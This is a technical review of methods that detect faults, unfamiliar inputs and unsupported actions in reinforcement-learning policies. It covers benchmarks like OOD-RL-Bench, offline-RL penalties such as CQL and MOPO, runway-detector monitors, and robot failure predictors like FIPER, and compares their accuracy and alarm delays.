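Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026. The agent controls a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander. The spacecraft's state consists of eight numbers, and the agent can fire one of three engines or none. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and that detector's average delay, the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A delay of 334 means no alarm came before the run ended.

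| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
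| Movements grow gradually too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The faults at the top of the table make the readings themselves look strange. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier, so the only sign of the fault is a mismatch with the agent's recent actions.

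The bottom row, which the benchmark calls action-conditioned dynamics, is hard partly because every step after the fault begins is labelled anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the fault has no direct effect. If the main engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that flagged every altered movement and treated the rest as normal would have an AUROC of only 0.625. A score of 0.636 may therefore be better than it looks.

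PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 of the 334 steps available. Its scores after a fault were usually higher than in a normal run, but they rarely crossed the threshold, which was the highest score on any held-out normal step. One unusual normal step is enough to set such a threshold very high. For movements that are too large, the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. A drone operator would probably prefer the time-series detector here, although it ranks second by AUROC alone.

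### Comparing each run with its clean twin

These AUROCs use a comparison that most earlier studies of agents lacked. If a test only starts a fault partway through a run and checks whether the scores rise, a detector whose score simply grows with time will seem to detect every fault. Scores can also rise in normal runs, for example because landing is harder to predict than descending.

Mittag and colleagues therefore run the same policy twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. At each step after the fault begins, they compare the two runs' scores, so any rise that occurs in both cancels out. They call this matched-time evaluation.

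The change was most striking for a detector based on Lyapunov exponents, which measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from similar ones in the normal data. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when scores from before and after the fault were compared, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, when the times were matched. On runs with no fault, its scores still separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.81, so most of its apparent success came from the passage of time.

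Many detectors can mistake drift within an episode for a fault. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) studied fifteen detectors in six environments. As a check, they labelled the later part of clean runs as faulty. Eight detectors, including PEDM, "detected" these nonexistent faults, while DEXTER passed the check. Aljaafari and colleagues evaluated DEEDEE by comparing steps before and after a fault in the same episode, so drift may have affected their figures.

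A stuck engine can push the lander far from where it would be at the same time step in a fault-free run, so matching the two runs by time may not compare similar situations. The kernel density score did best on this fault because the lander ended up in unusual places, which is useful for raising an alarm but doesn't identify the engine as the cause. A real drone also has no matching fault-free run to compare with during flight, so matching by time can improve a test of the detector but not the detector itself.

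### Running the model backwards

The detector that Mittag and colleagues proposed in the six-environment study, in November 2026, is called ACTI. It addresses an ambiguity in prediction error. A large error may indicate a fault, or it may come from a moment that is always hard to predict, such as touchdown. ACTI trains one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to recover the current state from the next, both given the action. It then subtracts their log-likelihoods:

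$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

If a moment is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel, much as a background model cancels the smoothness of an image. ACTI then compares the difference with its usual mean and standard deviation at the same step of normal runs, and averages the result over the last *L* = 20 steps:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} z_{t-j}$$

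If the difference at step 300 is normally 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give *z* = 3. Counting deviations in both directions was essential. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the AUROC was 0.92 with the absolute deviation but close to 0.5 when only high values, or only low ones, counted as unusual.

The test was more careful than most because the researchers trained ten policies for each environment and chose the severity of each fault before running any detector. The six environments included LunarLander, several simulated walking robots and Breakout. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. PEDM was the best of the established methods at 0.917, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.827. ACTI's advantage was greatest for the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827.

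The backward model did not measurably contribute to this result. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner and did slightly better on a measure of precision. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that comparing each step with its usual value already removes much of the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too similar for the backward model to add much.

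Most of the measured gains came from simpler changes. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040 but lengthened the delay by about four steps. Comparing each step with its own normal value, rather than with one average for the whole run, added 0.009, and giving the models the action added 0.010. The gain from averaging is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately, so averaging PEDM's scores might close much of the gap.

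The small benefit from the action is surprising after the propeller example, but these policies were nearly deterministic, so a model that receives the state can mostly infer the action. In an earlier pilot with one policy and no matched times, the estimated benefit was 0.09, nine times as large.

ACTI's main score also leaves out the hardest faults. Only four of the nine faults could be adjusted reliably in all six environments: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, sudden shifts in all readings and stuck actuators. Late readings were hard to detect where the researchers could test them, and ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 in LunarLander and Breakout. For faults that depend on the action, ACTI reached about 0.90 in Breakout, compared with 0.60 for PEDM. No detector exceeded 0.65 on these faults in Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed swinging arm.

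A detector's speed may matter as much as a few hundredths of AUROC on a small aircraft. ACTI needed 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, and PEDM needed 222 microseconds. DEXTER typically needed 18 milliseconds, which is too slow for a controller that acts every 10 milliseconds.

The delays in this study, 11 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM, look far better than those in OOD-RL-Bench, but the two studies used different faults and thresholds. The threshold here allowed alarms on 5% of normal steps. At that rate, alarms raised at random would have an average delay of only 19 steps, so a short delay means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. The Mahalanobis distance and DEXTER were slower than random, with delays of 53 and 46 steps, because their false alarms tend to come in clusters.

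### A fault is not a wrong action

All these tests label a step as anomalous if the researchers had introduced a fault by then, whether or not the policy did anything wrong. If a policy compensates for a worn propeller and lands safely, a detector that raises no alarm is still marked as missing hundreds of anomalous steps. If the policy makes a bad decision in a run without faults, an alarm counts as false.

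OOD-RL-Bench creates five of its nine faults by recording a normal landing and then adding noise, delays or other distortions to the recording. The policy never encounters these faults, and the recorded actions are the ones it chose from the correct readings. An AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise therefore shows that the distorted recording is easy to recognise, but not what the policy would have done with the noisy readings.

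## How are unsupported actions detected when a policy is learned from logged data?

The detectors described so far monitor a finished policy. A related problem arises during training when a policy learns from a fixed log instead of by trial and error. The unfamiliar inputs are then actions that the learning algorithm itself proposes.

Researchers call this setting offline reinforcement learning. Suppose the drone's engineers have a thousand hours of logged flights by human pilots. They want a policy that flies better than the pilots, but they don't want to fly half-trained policies. Their log consists of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), where *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and *s′* is the next state. The policy that chose the logged actions, here the pilots', is called the behaviour policy, *π_β*. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, copies the behaviour policy,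 so it is unlikely to do much better than the pilots. To improve on them, the algorithm has to estimate how well other actions would have turned out.

It does this with action values. *Q(s, a)* is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts for *γ^t* of its size. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. Q-learning trains a network to match this target:

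$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, so the network learns its estimate for one state partly from its own estimate for the next.

### How one error spreads

The next state *s′* comes from the log, but the action *a′* with the highest estimated value may not. An action is unsupported, or out-of-distribution, if the log has almost no examples of it in similar states. For example, the log may have many examples of full throttle above the rooftops but none under a bridge. The network still outputs a value for full throttle under a bridge, and nothing in the log shows whether that value is right. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

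These errors can do harm even if they aren't optimistic on average. Suppose every state offers ten actions whose true values are all 0, and the estimates have independent errors with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of the ten estimates has an expected value of about 1.54, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the target is too high by 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 1.52 after one update. If the next update starts from these inflated values and takes the maximum over ten fresh errors, the bias becomes 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) ≈ 3.03. It keeps growing until it levels off at 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or about 150. Errors in real networks are neither independent nor fresh at each update, so the exact figure is only illustrative.

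Agents that learn by trial and error also overestimate values, but they tend to try the overrated action and observe that it returns less than estimated. An agent learning from a fixed log cannot test the action this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the tendency of maximisation to select overestimated values, which affects all Q-learning, from the additional offline problem that the selected action may lie outside the data.

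Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm on the same stored transitions, but only one agent chose the actions in those transitions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon learned to prefer actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

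### Modelling the logged behaviour

BCQ restricts the policy to actions close to those the behaviour policy might take. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log to generate such actions for a given state. The policy draws *n* candidates from it, adjusts each by at most a small amount *Φ*, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With *n* = 1 and *Φ* = 0, this is behavioural cloning, and with unlimited *n* and *Φ* it approaches Q-learning.

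Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simplified version of BCQ, with a finite table of states and deterministic dynamics, learns a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy from any logged state, provided the log contains whole trajectories. In their experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, and it did much better than a noisy demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline methods did not outperform the behaviour policy when the data came from a single one.

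Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability density of an action directly. They count an action as supported if *π_β(a|s)* exceeds a threshold *ε*. Enforcing this in every state is impractical, so their method, SPOT, trains the policy *π* to maximise a sum instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,Q(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda \log \pi_\beta(\pi(s) \mid s)\,\big]$$

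A variational autoencoder gives an approximate lower bound on the log density. A larger *λ* keeps the policy closer to common actions, which reduces extrapolation error but may exclude the best policy.

### Lowering values without a detector

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to identify unsupported actions at all. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training loss for *Q*:

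$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, and the second is the average value of the logged actions. Suppose three actions have estimated values of 1, 1 and 5, and the pilots always took the first. The penalty is then *α*(5.04 − 1) = 4.04*α*. Reducing it mostly means lowering the third value and raising the first. If the third action is excellent and appears often in the log, the second term offsets the first term's downward effect on its value.

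Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough *α*, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the policy's average over actions, so the estimate for an individual logged action can still be too high. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some probability in the logged data, so it doesn't cover actions that nobody tried. In three simulated tasks, though, CQL underestimated the policy's true return, while the methods they compared it with tended to overestimate it.

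On D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, CQL helped most when the data came from a mixture of policies. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On a log that mixed random and expert walking, CQL scored 91.1 and no other method in the comparison scored above 2.7. On data from a single policy, CQL did little or no better than the other methods.

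### Penalising doubtful predictions

Another approach is to learn a model of the transition dynamics and train the policy on trajectories that the model generates. The policy can then exploit the model's mistakes, for example by flying through a gap that exists only in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

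If *u* were a true upper bound on the model's error and *λ* were large enough, the penalised return would never exceed the real one. In practice, *u* is the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state, which is not guaranteed to bound the error. *u* also increases with ordinary randomness, so MOPO could penalise flying down a gusty street even if the pilots had flown there thousands of times.

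*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses an explicit detector instead. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, which treats a state-action pair as unknown if ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold. Disagreement is the largest average distance between two networks' predictions. Any unknown pair sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −*κ* at every step. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark configurations, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

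The two penalties can lead to different policies. Suppose a shortcut takes three doubtful steps and saves the drone enough time to earn 20 extra units of reward. If MOPO subtracts 2 at each step, the shortcut is still worth taking. With *κ* = 1 and a discount of 0.99, entering HALT reduces the return by about 100, so MOReL's policy would avoid the shortcut. Kidambi and colleagues note that the detector can mark a pair as unknown even where the model is accurate, because it flags every pair for which accuracy can't be guaranteed.

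### Novelty scores for actions

Exploration methods add a bonus for novelty to the reward. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, subtract one instead. It matters where they subtract it. Every pair (*s*, *a*) in the log is familiar, so its novelty *b(s, a)* is near zero and subtracting it from the logged reward would change almost nothing. They therefore subtract it from the value of the proposed next action:

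$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s', a') - b(s', a')\big]$$

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* uses the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder as *b*, the penalty it subtracts from the reward for unsupported actions. The paper also tested random network distillation (RND), which scores novelty by the error in predicting a random network's outputs, but RND separated logged actions from others too poorly in its continuous-control experiments.

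Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. RND distinguished logged actions from random or noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor network had two fewer layers than the target network, though they couldn't confirm that this caused the different result.

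A policy trained with this apparently good detector still performed badly. One test of the cause was to remove the action values and train the policy only to minimise novelty, which should have led it to copy the logged actions. With most network designs, the novelty stayed high, and the policy sometimes moved further from the logged actions. In a small two-dimensional example, the gradients of the novelty score were noisy and pointed towards the logged action only when the policy was already close to it. The gradients became smooth when the random network used FiLM, a design in which the state sets a scale and an offset for each feature computed from the action.

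A detector can rank familiar and unfamiliar actions well and still be of little use in training, because the policy has to follow the score's gradient to lower the score. AUROC measures only the ranking, not whether the gradient is useful. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) report that random network distillation also gives inconsistent bonuses, which they address by having the predictor learn from several random networks.

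### When the rare action is the best one

A novelty score for camera images can treat rarity as a warning, but a rare action may be what the engineers hope to find. Suppose it is faster to pass a pylon on the right, but the pilots did so only 1% of the time and passed on the left the other 99%. SPOT's penalty favours the left by *λ* × log 99, or about 4.6*λ*, so the policy passes on the right only if the estimated gain is larger. If BCQ samples ten candidate actions, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them passes on the right.

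An action's share of the log is also a poor measure of how much evidence the log contains about that action. If the pilots passed the pylon on the right 1% of the time, a log of 100 passes has one example, whose outcome may have been luck, while a log of a million passes has 10,000, which is plenty to estimate the value. The theory behind CQL does take the number of examples into account, and it allows a smaller penalty as the log grows.

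*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises only actions whose density falls below the threshold, which removes part of the problem. With a threshold under 1%, the policy could choose freely between left and right. CQL has a related difficulty when good behaviour is rare. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance fell as the proportion of random actions in a mixed log increased.

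Sometimes the best action isn't in the log. Yu and colleagues took logs of a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant running forwards, then changed the reward to favour jumping for the cheetah and running at a 30-degree angle for the ant. The table gives total reward per episode.

| Task | Best logged episode | MOPO | Same kind of model, no penalty | Best method without a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
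| Cheetah jumping | 1,809 | 4,017 | 2,971 | 1,070 |
| Ant at an angle | 2,312 | 2,531 | 14 | 2,333 |

By departing from the logged behaviour, the cheetah policy scored more than twice the best logged result. Much of that gain came from the learned model, since the policy did well even without a penalty. The ant policy failed almost completely without the penalty.

*Beyond Penalization* introduces DOSER, a method intended to separate useful unsupported actions from harmful ones. DOSER flags an action as unsupported if a diffusion model trained on the log reconstructs it poorly. A dynamics model then predicts the state that the action would lead to. If that state is familiar and its value is at least that of the state that would follow the best log-like action, DOSER raises the action's value. Otherwise, it lowers it. DOSER therefore depends on the dynamics model being accurate for actions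 that the log hardly contains, which the paper lists as a limitation.

DOSER scored slightly higher when it treated promising flagged actions differently from the rest. Averaged over nine D4RL logs, its score was 91.6 when it penalised all flagged actions equally, 92.1 when it did not penalise the promising ones, and 93.2 when it also rewarded them.

### How much the benchmarks have improved

Those nine logs cover three simulated robots and three mixtures of good and mediocre behaviour. Several of the other methods also have published results on them.

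| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 51.9 |
| CQL (2020) | 77.6 |
| SPOT (2022) | 85.9 |
| RND with FiLM (2023) | 91.4 |
| DOSER (2026) | 93.2 |

Progress has slowed as scores approach the expert's level. DOSER leads A2PR, a method from 2024, by only 0.2 points. On a wider set of 18 logs, Nikulin and colleagues' method averaged 85.2, while its underlying algorithm averaged 16.2 without a novelty penalty. A method that can need up to 50 value networks also averaged 85.2.

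IQL did worse than SPOT on the nine logs above but better on mazes, where it averaged 65 and SPOT averaged 60. The maze logs contain only fragments of the route, and the policy has to join them together. IQL does not need to detect unsupported actions because its training never uses the value of an action outside the log.

These scores also depend on testing policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Wu and colleagues chose *λ* from fewer than ten settings by running the resulting policies in the simulator, and they acknowledge that such extensive testing isn't practical in real applications. The drone's engineers would have to fly several candidate policies, some of them probably bad, to find the right penalty. DOSER's best settings also vary with the data, since narrow logs need a lower detection threshold and a stronger penalty than diverse ones.

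No single approach has replaced the others. *SMAC* (2026) still describes most offline methods as keeping the policy near the data, restricting which actions enter the target, or lowering the values of unsupported actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, computing targets from actions whose values are less uncertain. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated trajectories where its model is unreliable, much as MOReL does. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains expert behaviour.

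### Unfamiliar actions in training, unfamiliar states in flight

A policy that has learned to avoid unsupported actions can still meet an unfamiliar state. Kumar and colleagues point out that the action values are never trained on unfamiliar states, because both *s* and *s′* come from the log, but that the policy may reach them once it acts. CQL's penalty, for example, applies only in logged states. If a gust tips the drone further than any pilot let it tip, the policy still outputs a command, and its training gives no particular reason to expect a cautious one.

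Action scores also become unreliable in states that no pilot encountered. A model of the pilots' behaviour estimates which actions are likely in a given state. It still produces a distribution over actions when the state is unfamiliar, and the policy's command may look typical under that distribution. A low novelty score for the action is therefore reassuring only if a separate score shows that the state is familiar. DOSER trains a separate diffusion model on states, but uses it during training to check predicted next states, not to monitor a policy in operation.

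MOPO and MOReL offer somewhat more protection, because their simulated trajectories can include states and actions that aren't in the log. Their penalties discourage routes that the model predicts will lead to unfamiliar states, so the policy is less likely to steer the drone into one. The penalties don't help when an unfamiliar state has a cause that the model doesn't include, such as a dirty lens or a worn propeller. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in a situation it hasn't encountered. Engineers who train the drone offline would therefore still need to monitor its states and transitions in flight.

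## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the policy will act wrongly?

Not by itself. A novelty score is only evidence of a coming error, and its strength varies a great deal between tasks.

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar and the action right or wrong, which makes four cases. Suppose the drone's camera produces 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the policy gives a wrong command on 5% of the familiar images and 40% of the unfamiliar ones:

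| | Right command | Wrong command |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar image | 60 | 40 |

An unfamiliar image is eight times as likely to lead to an error as a familiar one. But a perfect OOD detector, which flags all 100 unfamiliar images and nothing else, catches only 40 of the 85 errors and blocks 60 correct commands. No improvement in OOD detection can catch the other 45 errors, because they occur on familiar images.

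Those alarms may still be worth having. Stopping on every unfamiliar image is worthwhile if 40 wrong commands would do more harm than 60 needless stops, which is true when an error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a stop. A crash is easily that much worse than a late parcel. But the detector matters less when unfamiliar images are rare. If 10 in 1,000 images are unfamiliar instead of 100, the policy makes about 54 errors and the perfect detector catches 4 of them.

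### What a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues made this comparison with real image classifiers. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of OOD data: three of new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of adversarial images. They tested two network designs on each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

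A classifier can't be right about an image from a class it has no label for, so new classes are the most favourable case for OOD detection. Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median scenario, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered versions of known classes, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

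The 7% figure depends on the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of familiar images and is tested on equal numbers of familiar images and images from new classes. For every 100 of each, it makes 6 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 100 belongs to a new class, the same detector misses 86% of the errors. A drone in regular service is probably closer to the second case.

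Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images and by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD detection. The benefit of clipping extreme features with ReAct was also clearer for error detection.

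Their results suggest that a novelty score can be made to respond more to errors simply by fitting the monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to the whole training set treats those images as examples of normal operation. Leaving such images out made the boxes much tighter and raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

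### Monitoring a runway detector

Two studies from 2026 apply model scope, the set of inputs a model gets right, to aircraft landing. Dario and colleagues trained a small network to find the runway in an image and tested it on 2,212 images of runways it had not seen. It failed their strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2% of the images.

They compared three monitors. The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range of a normal landing approach. The OOD monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The model-scope monitor draws boxes around the network's features, as Outside-the-Box does, but uses only features from correct detections. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

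| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Right outputs blocked (share of all images) | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Alarms raised at random would coincide with an error 20% of the time, so the OOD monitor's alarms carried almost no information about whether the network was wrong. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with less than half as many needless alarms. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but blocked 31% of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too large for a safety-critical system.

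The results were very different when the researchers corrupted the images. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of images. The OOD monitor flagged almost every noisy image, so it caught all the errors but also blocked nearly all the correct outputs. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. One possible reason is that this monitor examines the features of runways the network has detected, so it may have nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

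Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the OOD monitor first, to remove plainly abnormal images, and then running the model-scope monitor on the rest. This order makes sense, but their OOD monitor uses four simple image properties, so it represents OOD detection poorly. They also classify any monitor that reads a network's features or outputs as model-scope, which would include the Mahalanobis and energy scores.

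*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* presents a detector that uses features people can interpret. The researchers take a network that locates the four corners of a runway and decompose its internal features into 512 recurring patterns, such as runway edges, threshold markings and the colour palette of a particular simulator. A small classifier checks which of these patterns are present. With only 34 patterns, it reached an AUROC of 0.96.

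That result does not show whether the detector would flag inaccurate predictions when the runway is in view. The researchers compared images containing the runway with crops in which all four of its corners lay outside the frame, so the detector only had to recognise that the runway was missing. Cases in which the runway is visible but the network locates it inaccurately are harder. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but a minority of much larger errors raised the average to 4.4. Errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

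### Predicting that a robot will fail

A single robot action is often hard to label as right or wrong, so researchers usually judge whether the whole run succeeded. A monitor should raise an alarm during runs that will fail, preferably early, and stay silent during the others.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for policies that learn from human demonstrations and sample a short plan of future actions, so the same observation can lead to different plans. FIPER combines a novelty score for observations with an uncertainty score for actions. It computes the novelty score by applying random network distillation to the policy's embeddings of the observations. The training data include only successful runs, which is similar to leaving misclassified images out of a monitor's training set.

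For the action score, FIPER samples a batch of plans from the policy, 30 to 256 of them in the tests. It divides the space around the robot into cells and counts how many plans would put the robot's hand in each cell at each future step:

$$s_{\text{act}}(t) = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \sum_{c} p_{i,c} \log_2 p_{i,c}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in a plan and *p_{i,c}* is the share of plans with the hand in cell *c* at step *i*. The score is the entropy of the plans, summed over the steps. Suppose the drone samples 32 plans for passing a pillar. If, at some step, 16 plans are in one cell on the left and 16 are in one cell on the right, the entropy at that step is 1 bit, even if the two routes are far apart. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would exaggerate the uncertainty in the first case, because it increases with the distance between the routes.

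FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A briefly unfamiliar input or brief uncertainty about which action to take is therefore not enough to raise an alarm.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, they changed things such as the size of the blocks, the position of the target or the way the rope was twisted. The twist was invisible in the first image and became apparent only when the robot laid down one end of the rope and that end sprang back.

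Across the five tasks, FIPER averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for its novelty score alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, and chance is 0.5.

For the simulated tasks, the researchers report how often the policy failed with and without their changes. We can also use those rates to check directly how well unfamiliarity predicts failure, by calculating the balanced accuracy of a perfect OOD detector that flags every run with an altered set-up and no others.

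| Task | Failures, usual set-up | Failures, altered set-up | Perfect detector of altered set-ups | FIPER's novelty score | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 11% | 43% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 40% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pushing the T | 60% | 71% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

In all three tasks, FIPER predicted failure better than a perfect detector of the researchers' changes would have. With the T-shaped object, the policy failed most of the time anyway, and an unfamiliar shape made only a small difference. In the stacking task, even the novelty score did better than the perfect detector. The score is computed at each moment of a run, so it can rise when a run with ordinary blocks reaches a state that successful runs did not.

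Requiring both signals before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms. With one common kind of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. In the main comparison, the novelty score alone flagged 55% of successful runs. The alarms also came later with FIPER, which detected failures after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 18% for the novelty score alone.

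The novelty score's contribution is less clear. The action score alone averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Adding the novelty score raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.01 in the three simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test runs each. Most of FIPER's advantage over the action score came from the chair task, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. But that task had only 20 test runs, and the improvement amounts to about four fewer false alarms.

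### FAIL-Detect and Sentinel

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which also learns only from successful runs. Its best score, logpZO, uses a flow that turns observation embeddings into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared distance of the flow's output from the origin. A full likelihood would also need a volume term, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

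Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with eight other scores on four simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks. The best score in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. An engineer would have to pick a score in advance, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

False alarms increased when the surroundings changed. The robots had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds based on ordinary successful runs, some scores flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but someone has to recognise the new setting and collect those runs.

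Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms may be justified, because many of the successful runs in altered settings were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. Similarly, if the drone nearly hits a wall but still reaches the landing pad, an alarm counts as false when the only standard is whether the parcel arrived.

Sentinel (2024), which Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks for erratic behaviour and lack of progress. It uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing, and a score called STAC to measure erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. If the drone plans steps 1 to 16, flies the first eight and plans again, both plans cover steps 9 to 16. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much the two sets differ over the shared steps.

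This measures the policy's consistency, not the familiarity of its input. It can mistake a normal decision for an error, because plans that went both left and right of a pillar will all go left once the drone has committed itself. The developers of FIPER tested STAC and logpZO on their own five tasks, with these averages:

| Score | What it measures | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Balanced accuracy |
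|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER's novelty score | Observations | 89% | 45% | 0.67 |
| STAC | Actions | 52% | 83% | 0.68 |
| logpZO | Observations | 55% | 84% | 0.69 |
| FIPER's action score | Actions | 92% | 56% | 0.74 |
| FIPER | Both | 92% | 65% | 0.78 |

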